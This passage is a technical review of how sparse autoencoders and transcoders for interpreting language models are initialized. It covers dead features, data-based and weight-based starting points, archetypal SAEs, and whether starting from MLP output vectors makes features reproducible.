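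Features can also die later, because of high learning rates or strong sparsity penalties. Wang and colleagues identify another cause in Adam, the usual training algorithm. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's past gradients, which goes stale while a feature is inactive, so the next update can be badly wrong when the feature fires again.

### Reviving dead features or preventing them

The early remedy for dead features was resampling, in which Bricken and colleagues periodically gave them new weights that pointed toward inputs the SAE reconstructed poorly. A later remedy, AuxK, adds a second loss that trains some dead features to reconstruct the error left by the active ones. In 2024 Gao and colleagues combined AuxK with the transposed start, and only 7% of the features in their 16-million-feature dictionary died.

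More recently, Wang and colleagues tested the transposed start without AuxK. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs of a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, using three seeds per method. Each SAE had 32,768 features, 50 of them active, and began with a transposed encoder. One method, Active Subspace Initialization, also restricts the initial directions to those in which the activations vary most.

| Method | Dead features | Normalized squared error |
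|---|---|---|
| Transposed start only | 16,144 | 0.334 |
| With AuxK | 55 | 0.322 |
| With Active Subspace Initialization | 4 | 0.317 |

The transposed start alone left 49% of the features dead. Adding the AuxK loss eliminated nearly all of these dead features, but the better start did the same without an extra loss and had a lower error.

Simon and colleagues set γ directly in synthetic data and found that AuxK gives no gradient to dead features whose inputs are always negative, because it applies ReLU before using them. These features can revive only when the SAE's bias learns the average activation, which is slow. At γ of 30 or more, the bias had moved only 50–70% of the way there after 2 million steps, and 75–90% of features were still dead. Anthropic uses a different loss that gives a gradient to every inactive feature, whatever its input.

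Starting the bias at the average is simpler. An SAE with such a bias subtracts it from the input before encoding and adds it back after decoding, which removes the constant shift. Simon and colleagues recommend the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the sampled activations, because it works better than the mean on some models. Centering reduced the share of features that were dead at the start from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3, and from 83% to near zero on the protein model ESM3. After training on a middle layer of ESM3, about 75% of features were dead without centering, about 25% with AuxK, and near zero with centering.

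Centering also improved the features that stayed alive. On ESM3, a centered SAE with 2,048 features captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an uncentered one with 8,192 features captured 73. Centering changed little for GPT-2 and Pythia, where γ is low. A transcoder's output bias cannot replace centering, because the shift that kills features comes from the average input, not the average output.

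### Peigné's toy experiment

Setting the bias from data fixes only the dictionary's center, but the features' directions can also come from data. *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders more quickly* (Peigné, 2023) tested this on synthetic data with known features. The data compressed 256, 512 or 1,024 sparse features into 128 dimensions, and each dictionary had the same number of features as its data.

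Peigné compared four starting points. Two were random, one using Xavier initialization and the other using orthogonal initialization, which makes the directions as close to perpendicular as possible. The other two used a sample of the data, either directly or after singular value decomposition (SVD), which extracts the main directions of variation. The score was the cosine similarity between each true feature and its closest learned feature, averaged over the true features.

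The raw samples gave a much better initial score, about 0.65 compared with under 0.30 for the orthogonal start. They also reached 0.95 sooner on average with 256 and 1,024 features, though not with 512. But the orthogonal start always got from 0.95 to 0.99 faster.

A data point is usually a mixture of features, which explains both the fast start and the slow finish. A point that contains two perpendicular features of equal strength has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each, but training still has to separate them. Peigné also suspected that rare features were missing from the sample or hidden behind common ones.

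Peigné tried three methods for finding rare features. The first subtracted the average of a batch from a random data point, the second subtracted the center of the point's cluster, and the third looked for outliers. Vectors found this way made up between 0.1% and 20% of the sample. The best result with 512 features was a speedup of about 10%, which came from the cluster method when its vectors made up 5% of the sample.

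This is weak evidence for the rare-feature idea, because the results did not follow a clear pattern across the many settings Peigné tried. With 256 features, for example, the cluster method beat the raw samples at 5%, 10% and 20%, but not at 15%. Peigné called the results "a bit weird and not very conclusive."

### Data points and active subspaces in real models

Anthropic tested a similar start on a language model in the October issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025). Its Data Point Initialization picks one random activation x for each feature, subtracts the average μ of the chosen activations, and mixes in a random Kaiming vector r:

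w = p(x − μ) + (1 − p)r

The vector w becomes the feature's encoder direction, and the decoder is the encoder's transpose. The start ranges from pure noise at p = 0 to pure data at p = 1.

On a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 that had only been through pretraining, an SAE with 524,000 features and p = 0.8 had about 17% lower L0 and about 4% lower squared error. Since both fell, the gain isn't just a different trade-off between them. The gains were smaller for a kind of crosscoder, a dictionary that covers several layers together. With p = 0.4, its L0 fell by about 1% and its error by about 2.3%. Anthropic asks readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments from a lab meeting.

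The proposed explanation for why data-based starting points help is that activations are denser in some directions than in others, and these starting points place features in the dense regions. OSU NLP Group's library documentation, *Datapoint Initialization*, adds that each feature starts with some inputs on which it "wins", so it receives a gradient. Neither explanation requires the data points to resemble true features.

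Active Subspace Initialization is a more direct test of whether starting in the right region helps, because its vectors are random within that region. Wang and colleagues compute an SVD of centered activations and keep the main directions, usually 768 out of 4,096. They draw random decoder vectors, project them onto those directions, and copy the decoder's transpose into the encoder. Using a random subspace of the same size made the SAEs worse, so the benefit comes from matching the data, not from having fewer dimensions.

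The subspace start's advantage over AuxK in squared error held over 15 seeds per method. It also held in other layers of Llama 3.1 8B and in Qwen3-8B, but there the subspace start did not always leave fewer features dead. In layer 7 of Llama, it left 5,308 dead, compared with 98 for AuxK, yet its error was 3% lower. Some of the features that AuxK revives evidently contribute little. With a million features, the subspace start again did not prevent dead features on its own. Combined with SparseAdam, an optimizer that updates only the features in use, it reduced them from 87% to under 1%.

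A better start does not necessarily give more interpretable features. In a blind rating of 100 features, half of them from ordinary SAEs, Wang and colleagues found no significant difference in how consistent the features' activations were. The method also did little for the residual stream, which has few unused directions. It failed when training began with many active features and became sparser later, as in Anthropic's recipe, because the features drifted out of the subspace during the dense phase. Features that start from the model's weights could drift in the same way.

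Wang and colleagues extended the method to Lorsa, a sparse replacement for attention layers, where it also used the original layer's weights. They passed each unit's reading direction through the original attention head to get its writing direction. The number of dead units fell sharply and reconstruction improved, but the comparison does not separate the effect of the weights from that of the subspace.

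### Archetypal SAEs

A starting point has no hold on the dictionary once training begins. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, tie the dictionary to data throughout. They first group the activations of a vision model into clusters with the k-means algorithm and store the cluster centers in a matrix C. The decoder is then

D = WC + Λ

where each row of W contains non-negative weights that add up to 1. Every feature is therefore a weighted average of cluster centers, plus a small correction Λ whose size cannot exceed a limit δ. With centers at (2, 0) and (0, 2) and no correction, a feature can be (1, 1) or any other point on the line between them, but never (−1, 0). Training adjusts W and Λ while C stays fixed.

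On the vision model DINOv2, the archetypal SAE seemed to solve seed dependence. The average cosine similarity between matched features in different runs was 0.927, compared with 0.542 for a TopK SAE. Reconstruction was almost equal, with an FVU of 0.107 for the archetypal SAE and 0.105 for the TopK SAE.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, attribute this agreement to the starting point. In the published code, W starts as the identity matrix, so the decoder starts as the cluster centers. Every run uses the same centers, so the decoders are identical before training, while those of ordinary TopK SAEs start far apart.

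To separate the effect of the starting point from that of the constraint, they initialized the decoder of an ordinary TopK SAE with the same cluster centers and trained it without the constraint. The distance below is the average of 1 minus the cosine similarity between matched features, so lower means more agreement. The vision test used DINOv2 on pictures of rabbits, and the language test used layer 6 of Pythia-160M.

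| SAE | Distance, vision | FVU, vision | Distance, language | FVU, language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 0.427 | 0.200 | 0.063 |
| Archetypal | 0.243 | 0.458 | 0.170 | 0.242 |
| TopK, cluster centers as start | 0.068 | 0.430 | 0.112 | 0.086 |

The shared start alone gave more agreement and better reconstruction than the full method. But its reconstruction was no better than with a random start, and somewhat worse on the language model. Cluster centers are averages of many activations, so they may be less useful starting points than Anthropic's individual data points, though nobody has compared the two under the same conditions.

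Brzozowski and Chung also ran the reverse test, in which archetypal SAEs kept the constraint but started from different random values of W and Λ. The distance to the nearest feature in the other run fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 over 50 million tokens. For ordinary TopK SAEs it fell to 0.17, so the constraint slowed convergence. They distinguish stability (agreement at the end of training) from stabilization (convergence from different starting points), and shared cluster centers can produce stability without stabilization.

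They found a second problem with the comparison's measure of agreement. If activations have a large average, all cluster centers point partly in its direction and look similar even when they represent different things. In Pythia, the average cosine similarity between two centers was 0.36 before centering and almost zero afterward. Fel and colleagues describe standardizing their data, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code. Their own tests used centered data, a single setting for each method and fairly short training, so the constraint may do better under other conditions.

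Fel and colleagues also ran collages of four objects through vision models and tested whether single features could identify the objects. This test does not depend on agreement between runs. Archetypal SAEs scored 94–96% and TopK SAEs 81–83%. However, the archetypal SAEs started from cluster centers and the TopK SAEs from random numbers, so the starting point could account for some of this advantage too.

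## How is a dictionary built from a model's weights?

A model's weights can't be copied directly into a dictionary, because the two differ in size and structure. An MLP layer of Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons, while Google's public transcoders for that layer have 262,144 features. Each gated neuron also has two input directions, while a feature has only one. Weight-based initialization methods vary mainly in how they handle these two mismatches.

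### Copying each neuron several times

The most direct method is Expansion Initialization, which copies every neuron several times, rescales the copies and adds noise to them. In *Brain Dump on Parameter Decompositions, Transcoders, etc*, Guy Dar proposed it for parameter decompositions and then extended it to transcoders. Dar had tested none of this and called the post a project proposal.

For a plain MLP the copying can be exact, because a transcoder as Dunefsky and colleagues define it is itself a plain ReLU MLP, only wider and trained to be sparse. Write w_i for the input weights of neuron i, b_i for its bias and v_i for its output vector. The original layer computes

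MLP(x) = Σ_i a_i v_i + b_out, with a_i = σ(w_i · x + b_i)

A wider dictionary can have m features for each neuron, all with input weights w_i, bias b_i and output vector v_i/m. Each copy has activation a_i, so the m copies together contribute m · a_i · v_i/m = a_i v_i, the same as the neuron. The wider dictionary computes the same function as the MLP, as long as it uses the same σ and lets every feature be active.

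In practice, the activation function σ usually changes. Many plain MLPs use GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU. GELU maps 1 to 0.84 and −1 to −0.16, while ReLU maps them to 1 and 0. Dar still considers the original MLP a reasonable approximation.

Dar asks for weights rescaled by the expansion factor m but doesn't specify which ones, and a gated neuron has three weight vectors to copy. Dividing only the output vector by m preserves the layer's function exactly, whereas dividing all three would shrink the layer's output by a factor of roughly m². With two copies per neuron, the output would start at about a quarter of the right size.

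Exact copies are no use for training, though, because they stay identical. Let e be the gradient of the loss with respect to the dictionary's output. The gradient for a copy's output vector is a_i e, and the gradient for its input weights is σ′(w_i · x + b_i)(e · v_i/m) x. Both gradients are the same for every copy of a neuron, so the copies receive the same updates and the wide dictionary can express only what the original MLP could. (TopK may break this symmetry if its cutoff falls inside a group of copies.) Adding a little random noise to each copy allows the copies to diverge during training.

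Ideally, the copies will specialize in different inputs that the neuron responds to. For example, each copy of the polysemantic neuron that Bricken and colleagues described might come to respond to one of its four kinds of text. Dar calls the strategy "initialize-and-pray," and the recipe does not guarantee that the copies will specialize this way.

### Copies crowd each other out under TopK

Suppose two neurons have activations 3 and 2 and output vectors v₁ and v₂, and the dictionary holds two copies of each neuron. The four features have activations 3, 3, 2 and 2, and their output vectors are v₁/2, v₁/2, v₂/2 and v₂/2. With all four active, the output is 3v₁ + 2v₂, which exactly equals the original output of the two neurons.

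TopK with k = 2 keeps the two largest activations, and both belong to copies of the first neuron. The output becomes 3v₁, which omits the second neuron's contribution. If v₁ and v₂ are perpendicular and have length 1, the squared error is 4, compared with a squared length of 13 for the correct output. Without copying, the same k would have kept both neurons and made no error.

If the dictionary contains m copies of each neuron, the k features active on a token represent only about k/m distinct neurons. Filling 262,144 features from 10,240 neurons takes about 26 copies of each neuron, so with k = 64 only two or three neurons could contribute to the output on any token.

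The noise barely helps at the start. In 2,560 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with the input. If the neuron's own direction has a similarity of 0.2 with the input, noise a tenth as long as the original vector changes the activation by about 1%. The four activations in the example might become 3.03, 2.97, 2.02 and 1.98, and TopK would still select both copies of the first neuron.

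A larger k early in training gives the copies time to separate. Shabalin and Piotrowski start their TopK transcoders at k = 256 and lower it to 32 between steps 1,500 and 10,000 of a 15,000-step run. They use this schedule with every initialization. JumpReLU doesn't fix the number of active latents, so it loses no neurons at first. But m active copies count m times toward L0, so the sparsity penalty pushes some of them to turn off.

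### The two effective encoders of a gated neuron

A feature in an ordinary transcoder has one encoder direction, so copying a gated neuron into it requires choosing a single direction to represent both W_gate and W_up. Shabalin and Piotrowski derive that direction from the neuron's gradient, which is the direction of input change that raises the activation fastest.

The activation is a = σ(g) · u, where g comes from the neuron's row of W_gate and u from its row of W_up. When g is large and positive, the usual choices of σ give σ(g) ≈ g with a slope of about 1. The gradient is then

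∇a ≈ u W_gate + g W_up

With g = 3 and u = 3, this is 3(W_gate + W_up), so the neuron responds to the sum of its two input directions. With g = 3 and u = −3, it is 3(W_up − W_gate), so the neuron responds to their difference. Shabalin and Piotrowski call the sum and the difference the neuron's effective encoders. They treat each neuron as two features, one for each sign of its activation, which gives 20,480 features for a layer of Gemma 3 4B.

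The sign of the difference matters when copying it into the dictionary. At g = 3 and u = −3, the activation is about −9, and the gradient points toward inputs that would raise it toward zero. A dictionary feature cannot have a negative activation, so it must represent −9 as a positive activation multiplied by the negative of the neuron's output vector. To fire on this input, the feature must read W_gate − W_up, which gives 3 − (−3) = 6. The opposite direction, W_up − W_gate, gives −6, so a ReLU feature that reads it would stay off.

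A short identity shows why the two directions separate so cleanly:

g · u = ¼[(g + u)² − (g − u)²]

At g = u = 3, the sum is 6 and the difference is 0. Changing u to −3 swaps these values, so each effective encoder is zero where the other is strongest.

The approximation is best when g and u have similar sizes. If W_gate and W_up are perpendicular and equally long, the gradient's cosine similarity with W_gate + W_up is 0.81 when g = 6 and u = 1, and it stays above 0.7 whenever g and u are both positive. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the two weight vectors were roughly perpendicular in the models they surveyed. They also sampled 300 neurons from three layers of Gemma 3 4B, and at high activations the average direction roughly matched the prediction.

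Even a feature with the right direction doesn't copy the neuron exactly. Doubling the input doubles both g and u, which roughly quadruples the neuron's activation but only doubles that of a ReLU feature with no bias. A feature scaled to give the correct output at g = u = 3 therefore gives about half the correct output at g = u = 6. Exact copying works for a plain MLP, but for a gated one it requires the dictionary's features to be gated too.

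Normalization can also leave a copied vector pointing in the wrong direction. Transformers usually normalize an MLP's input and multiply each entry by a learned weight before applying the neuron's input weights. A dictionary that reads the vector before normalization therefore needs those learned weights multiplied into its encoder. Gemma 3 also normalizes the MLP's output, so a decoder that predicts the normalized output needs a similar correction. Shabalin and Piotrowski make both adjustments when they compare existing transcoders with neurons, and a method that copies neurons has to make them too.

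### Seeding only the decoder or only the encoder

Expansion Initialization takes both the encoder and decoder sides of each feature from the model, but the recipes researchers have actually built take only one. SAE-MD (for mirror decoder) initializes an SAE's decoder with the MLP's output vectors. 菊谷, 北田 and 原 (2026) justify this in *MLPの重みを反映したSparse Autoencoderの初期化手法の提案* by comparing two sums. A transformer layer adds Σ a_i v_i to the running vector, and an SAE describes the running vector as a sum of decoder directions weighted by feature activations. If the MLP's contribution dominates the running vector, the two sums describe nearly the same vector, so the MLP's output vectors are natural candidates for the decoder directions.

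The SAE needs both each output vector and its negative because its activations are never negative. Suppose a neuron has output vector (1, 0) and activation −2, so it contributes (−2, 0). A feature with decoder direction (1, 0) can't produce this vector, but one with direction (−1, 0) can, with an activation of 2. SAE-MD therefore initializes the decoder as [U, −U], where U holds all the output vectors.

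The mirrored half, −U, matters more in gated MLPs than in plain ones. Leaving it out for a gated model would lose the negative activations, which are about half of the strong ones. A plain GELU neuron never goes below about −0.17, so its negative copy would represent little, and a plain ReLU neuron is never negative, so it doesn't need a copy. Gemma 2 2B, the model on which 菊谷 and colleagues tested the recipe, is gated.

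Mirroring also fixes the dictionary size at twice the number of neurons. Gemma 2 2B has 9,216 neurons per layer, so the SAE has 18,432 features. The recipe adds no noise, so every run starts with the same decoder regardless of random seed, which matters when judging how well the runs agree later.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that the MLP's contribution dominates. The running vector also contains everything that the attention sublayer and all earlier layers have added to it. 菊谷 and colleagues ignore this part and leave it to future work. The dictionary can still represent it, since 9,216 vectors in 2,304 dimensions can almost certainly combine into any vector when both signs are available. But this may take many features at once, in which case training has to move the directions to make the combination sparse.

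In neuron initialization, Shabalin and Piotrowski start each row of a transcoder's encoder at the effective encoder of a randomly chosen neuron in the layer, and add 10% Gaussian noise so that rows copied from the same neuron can diverge. The decoder starts at zero, as in the random initialization of Paulo and colleagues, and training is otherwise unchanged.

Because the decoder starts at zero, no feature writes anything at first, so there is no need to choose how to rescale the copies. Training also has to find the output vectors. A feature's decoder first learns the average error on the inputs where the feature fires. If neuron i is strongly active on those inputs, its output vector is part of the error every time, while the contributions of other neurons largely cancel unless they tend to be active on the same inputs. A decoder that ends up close to a neuron's output vector was therefore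 learned in training, while a matching encoder may only be left over from the initialization.

Neuron initialization works at any width, but the number of copies of each neuron is random. With 262,144 features and 20,480 effective encoders, each encoder has about 13 copies on average. With 32,768 features the average is 1.6, and if each row is drawn independently, about a fifth of the effective encoders get no feature.

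OpenMOSS's *Transcoder (Per-Layer Transcoder)*, part of the documentation for the Llamascopium software library, recommends an option that copies the MLP layer's weights into the transcoder's decoder. The option is used with a search for the encoder and decoder scale that gives the lowest initial error, an output bias set at the geometric median, and an encoder bias based on the features' average input. According to OpenMOSS, the transcoder then starts from a good approximation of the MLP and converges faster, but the documentation includes no measurements.

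The initialization could plausibly approximate the MLP's computation if the encoder came from the MLP too, but the documented option covers only the decoder. If the encoder is random, each feature writes a neuron's output vector on inputs unrelated to that neuron, so the initialization doesn't approximate the MLP's computation. The search over scales would then probably settle on a small one to reduce the error. The decoder might still be a useful start, since it already contains the vectors that the MLP writes.

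| Recipe | What it takes from the weights | Noise | Scaling | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion Initialization | Encoder and decoder | Yes, amount left open | Division by the number of copies | A multiple of the MLP's width |
| SAE-MD | Decoder of an SAE | None | None | Twice the MLP's width |
| Neuron initialization | Encoder of a transcoder | 10% Gaussian | Not needed, since the decoder starts at zero | Any, but narrow dictionaries miss some neurons |
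| Llamascopium option | Decoder of a transcoder | None documented | Search for the lowest initial error | No documented way to fill a wider dictionary |

### Using the neurons during training

Some proposals use the original weights throughout training. In *Appendix to "Brain Dump on Parameter Decompositions, Transcoders, etc."*, Dar doubts that initialization alone will be enough and relays two ideas from conversations.

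Ariel Bereslavsky suggested updating a neuron's copy only on inputs where the original neuron is active. The model's activations would then determine which inputs update each feature. A neuron could count as active if its activation is above zero, above a small threshold or in the top k. Alternatively, the size of the update could depend on how active the neuron is.

Shabalin and Piotrowski's Neuron Feature Transcoders use a stricter version of this. Each neuron and sign has 16 features, for a total of 327,680 in a layer of Gemma 3 4B. A feature can fire only when its parent neuron is among the layer's most active, and at most four features per parent can be candidates for the final k places. With k = 32, the active features therefore come from at least eight different parents whenever all the places are filled. The constraint raised the FVU by 0.026 in the setting they tested.

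The other idea in Dar's appendix came from Dan Barzilay. Training would learn a matrix E that mixes the original weights, instead of learning new ones, so that each feature is a combination of neurons. Expansion Initialization corresponds to an E made of stacked identity matrices. Dar suspects that this would make it easier to move information between features during training, because changing one coefficient adds or removes a whole neuron. However, each feature of a Gemma 3 4B transcoder would need 10,240 coefficients on each side instead of 2,560 vector entries. And since 10,240 neurons can presumably combine into any direction, E doesn't restrict which directions the features can take unless it is kept sparse.

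Shabalin and Piotrowski get the sparsity from an extra term in the training loss. They begin with neuron initialization, and at every step they find the four neurons whose input and output directions are most similar to a feature's encoder and decoder. The loss is lower when the feature lies close to a combination of those four, and the encoder and decoder have to use the same neurons. This raised FVU by 0.018 compared with an ordinary transcoder.

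### Do the weights contain the features?

Dar justifies all these recipes by arguing that the weights must contain the information needed to take features out of superposition. An MLP's output is by definition a combination of its output vectors, so those vectors capture everything the layer can produce. Dar also compares neurons with the data points that Peigné used, which are plentiful, often correlated, and hard to sample in a way that represents every feature. The neurons are a small, fixed set, and the model's nonlinearity has already pushed them toward being sparse.

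The first part of this argument is weaker than it seems, because if the output vectors span the whole space, every direction is a combination of them, including directions the model never uses. The value of an initialization depends on whether the wanted features lie near single neurons, because training starts there.

A feature can be made entirely of neurons and still be far from each one. If it is an equal mix of n perpendicular neurons, its cosine similarity with any of them is 1/√n. For four neurons the similarity is 0.5, so any of the four is still a useful starting point. For 130 neurons it is about 0.09, and starting at one of them is no better than starting at random, because a random direction in 2,560 dimensions comes roughly that close to the nearest of 20,480 others.

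Shabalin and Piotrowski describe one of the more favorable cases. They prompted Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word for "red" and looked at layer 22. Three relevant neurons were active, but none responded only to "red". One responded to "red" and "transparent", one to color words in general, and one to similar-sounding words such as "ted" and "teddy". A TopK transcoder had learned two more specific features for "red". One feature's decoder had a cosine similarity of 0.73 with the output vector of the red-and-transparent neuron, and 0.85 with a weighted sum of four neurons. For the other feature, the similarities were 0.58 and 0.78.

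Training that started from a copy of the red-and-transparent neuron would have begun fairly close to both features. It would still have had to add the color neuron and remove the response to "transparent", which is the separation Dar hopes for. The example covers one prompt, and Shabalin and Piotrowski treat it as preliminary.

Other concepts seem to have no nearby neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for detectors of 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B. For each pair, they picked the neuron that best predicted it and checked the text on which that neuron fired most strongly. That text never contained the pair, whereas for transcoder features it did in 75.6% of cases. Several neurons may still represent a pair jointly, but a feature copied from any one neuron would start out responding mainly to something else.

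Dar thinks the weights alone might in theory be enough, but expects that data will be needed to separate the features correctly. For example, one proposal in the appendix turns Barzilay's matrix around, so that each neuron becomes a sparse combination of features. If the dictionary has at least as many features as the layer has neurons, the sparsest solution is to make each neuron a feature, which doesn't separate any features. A further condition, such as sparse activations on real text, has to rule this out.

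Information about meaning can provide a different condition. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) introduces ROTATE, which splits a single neuron's weights into channels tied to the model's vocabulary. On two layers of an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, ROTATE scored 0.46–0.47 for faithfulness and 55–60% for completeness, where chance would give 20%. A simpler method lists the 50 tokens that the weight vector matches best, removes them and repeats. On 20 neurons from the same layers, it scored 0.10 for faithfulness and 4% for completeness. A neuron's weights appear to hold several recoverable meanings, but reading off the best-matching tokens does not separate them. Channels like these could give a dictionary more specific starting directions than noisy copies of the whole neuron.

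## Does starting an SAE from MLP output vectors make its features reproducible?

Two SAEs that start from the same MLP output vectors can finish training with almost identical features, even if the data order differs. 菊谷 and colleagues reported this in March 2026 for SAE-MD, whose decoder starts as an MLP layer's output vectors and their negatives. However, the two decoders were identical before training, so the final match doesn't show that training led both runs to the same features.

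### The SAE-MD experiment

菊谷 and colleagues trained JumpReLU SAEs on the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Each SAE had 18,432 features and trained on 500 million tokens from the Pile. They trained ordinary SAEs and SAE-MD at L0 values of 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320, with seeds 24 and 42 for each combination. The seed set both the random initial weights and the order of the data, much as in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*.

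菊谷 and colleagues compared the two seeds using the Hungarian matching of Paulo and Belrose. They show the result for L0 = 320, where many features of the ordinary SAEs had a partner with a cosine similarity of 0.6 or more, but a sizable group had similarities of only about 0.2. With SAE-MD, almost all the similarities were close to 1.0. They conclude that the seed no longer affects which features the SAE learns, but they don't give the percentage of shared features for either method.

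L0 = 320 is probably the easiest of the five levels for this test. When an SAE can combine 320 directions, even poorly chosen ones can reconstruct a vector of 2,304 entries fairly well, so moving them during training lowers the loss less. With only 20 active features, each direction has to fit the data more closely, so agreement between seeds would be more informative.

### Equal benchmark scores

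菊谷 and colleagues checked whether the features were still useful by running SAEBench, a public test suite for SAEs, with Google's Gemma Scope SAEs as a reference. Higher scores are better on all eight measures.

| Measure | What it tests | SAE-MD and ordinary SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the original vector | Almost equal |
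| Automated interpretability | Whether a description of a feature predicts where it fires | Almost equal |
| Sparse probing | Whether a few features are enough to identify a concept | Equal within the spread of scores |
| Absorption | Whether general features still fire where more specific ones also apply | Equal within the spread |
| RAVEL | Whether an edit can change one attribute of a thing and leave the others alone | Equal within the spread |
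| Spurious correlation removal | Whether editing features removes a misleading cue | Equal within the spread |
| Unlearning | Whether an edit can erase chosen knowledge without harming other abilities | Both low, around 0.1 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether editing one class's features leaves predictions for other classes alone | Both low, around 0.1 |

The seed made almost no difference to these scores for either ordinary SAEs or SAE-MD. Since the ordinary SAEs learned partly different features from each seed, this suggests that the benchmark isn't very sensitive to the exact feature directions.

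Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They used the same model, layer, software library and number of training tokens as 菊谷 and colleagues, but with 73,728 features and different text. In one variant, they trained the decoder vectors but required each to keep a set minimum cosine similarity to its random starting direction. The results below are for BatchTopK, which applies the TopK rule across a whole batch of inputs, with an average of 160 active features per input.

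| Decoder | FVU | Sparse probing | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free to move | 0.148 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Similarity with start at least 0.80 | 0.215 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| At least 0.90 | 0.266 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| At least 0.95 | 0.309 | 0.637 | 0.681 |

The reconstruction error doubled under the tightest limit, but the RAVEL score barely fell. A JumpReLU SAE with its decoder frozen at random vectors scored 0.702 on sparse probing, compared with 0.704 for a fully trained one. Directions this close to a random start have almost no chance of aligning with any particular feature of the model. The trained SAEs had significantly better reconstruction in all 30 of Korznikov and colleagues' comparisons, so describing the constrained SAEs as matching them, as the paper does, is too generous on that measure. But the results show that an SAE can score well on several of the other measures when its decoder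 has hardly learned anything.

SAE-MD's equal scores could therefore come from a decoder that stayed close to the MLP's output vectors, and they don't show that those vectors are the right features. In Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic data, where the 3,200 true features occurred with realistically uneven frequencies, JumpReLU SAEs explained 71% of the variance but recovered less than a tenth of them.

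### The runs were identical at the start

Before training, the decoders of the two SAE-MD runs have a similarity of exactly 1.0 for every feature. The Hungarian algorithm would pair them perfectly, so a plot of decoder similarities would look almost the same before training as after it. Two ordinary SAEs start from unrelated random vectors with similarities near zero. Their decoders match only if training leads both to the same features, whereas the SAE-MD decoders match as long as training doesn't move them far apart.

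The encoder similarities were also close to 1.0, but 菊谷 and colleagues don't state how they initialized SAE-MD's encoder. If they copied the transposed decoder, as most SAE recipes do, the encoders were also identical at the start. If they drew the encoders at random for each seed, training must have raised the similarities from near zero. Even that increase would be weak evidence about the features, because the encoder is trained to find good activations for a given decoder. Two runs with nearly the same decoder and similar data will tend to learn the same encoder, whether or not the decoder directions mean anything.

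But a shared start doesn't guarantee agreement. Li's two SAEs with a common random start lost most of their matches during training, and Brzozowski and Chung's SAEs with shared cluster centers drifted apart slightly. SAE-MD's agreement seems higher than in either case. This may be because the MLP's output vectors lie near a good solution, so training leaves them in place. But the experiments also used different models and sparsity rules, and training with JumpReLU and 320 active features may not change the decoder much.

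### How far did the features move?

The distance between each trained feature and its starting vector would help to separate these explanations. Suppose a feature's decoder vector has cosine similarity c with its starting vector in both runs, and let r be the cosine similarity between the two directions in which it moved away. The similarity between the two trained vectors is then

c² + (1 − c²) r

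If c = 0.8 and the two runs moved the feature in unrelated directions, r is about 0 and the trained vectors have a similarity of 0.64. A similarity of 0.99 could mean that the feature hardly moved, with c at about 0.995, or that it moved a long way in nearly the same direction in both runs, which for c = 0.8 would require r to be about 0.97.

Korznikov and colleagues' measurements suggest that either is possible. They tracked the decoder of an ordinary JumpReLU SAE with 160 active features. After 5% of training, its FVU had fallen to 0.20, compared with 0.14 at the end, but most decoder vectors were still very close to their random starts. After 10%, the vectors' similarities to their starts were concentrated around 0.8. They don't report the similarities at the end of training, by which time the features may have moved much further. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many transcoder features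 also stay near their random starts.

Anyone with the trained SAE-MD models could compute c, since the starting vectors are part of Gemma 2 2B's public weights. If c is near 1 for most features, the SAE-MD dictionary is mainly the MLP's output vectors, with an encoder trained to use them. If c is much lower, the data must have moved the features in the same way in both runs. That would be evidence of learning, although a different start might have led to different features.

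### The part of the vector that bypasses the MLP

The argument for SAE-MD assumes that the MLP's output, m, dominates the running vector. It leaves out z, everything already in the vector when it reaches the MLP. This is a strong assumption by layer 12, where z contains the token's initial embedding and the outputs of at least 12 attention sublayers and at least 11 earlier MLPs. If z were three times as long as m and at right angles to it, m would account for only 10% of the vector's squared length. The SAE would then mostly be reconstructing z, and there is no obvious reason to prefer layer 12's output vectors for that. 菊谷 and colleagues don't measure the actual proportion.

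Gemma 2, like Gemma 3, normalizes the MLP's output, so SAE-MD's decoder would also need the learned normalization weights to match the directions the layer writes.

This affects what a match between two runs means, but not the measured agreement, since two runs can match even if the argument for their starting point is wrong. A feature that stays near an MLP output vector could be something that layer writes, or a convenient direction for reconstructing what earlier layers wrote. Training the SAE on the MLP's output alone would remove z from the problem and test the idea where it is most likely to work.

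### Controls that require new training runs

The most direct control would repeat Li's design on Gemma 2 2B by training two ordinary JumpReLU SAEs from the same random initial weights, with the data in different orders. If their features also matched at close to 1.0, a shared start would be enough to explain SAE-MD's agreement. If they matched much less well, something about the MLP's vectors would be making SAE-MD's features reproducible.

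Any benefit from starting with the output vectors could come from their arrangement rather than their connection to the model. The arrangement includes their lengths and the angles between them, and in SAE-MD every vector also has an exact opposite. A second control could apply one random rotation to the whole set and start both runs from the result. The rotation preserves all the lengths and angles but points the vectors in arbitrary directions. If the rotated start gave the same agreement and benchmark scores, the model's weights would have contributed nothing that the experiment could detect. If the rotated vectors moved much further during training than the original ones, the original directions would fit the activations better, as the argument for SAE-MD predicts.

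Researchers could also run SAE-MD twice on a copy of Gemma with random weights. Gerasimov and colleagues found that ordinary SAEs have few stable features on a GPT-2 with random weights. If the two SAE-MD runs still agreed almost perfectly, their agreement could not be evidence of anything the model had learned.

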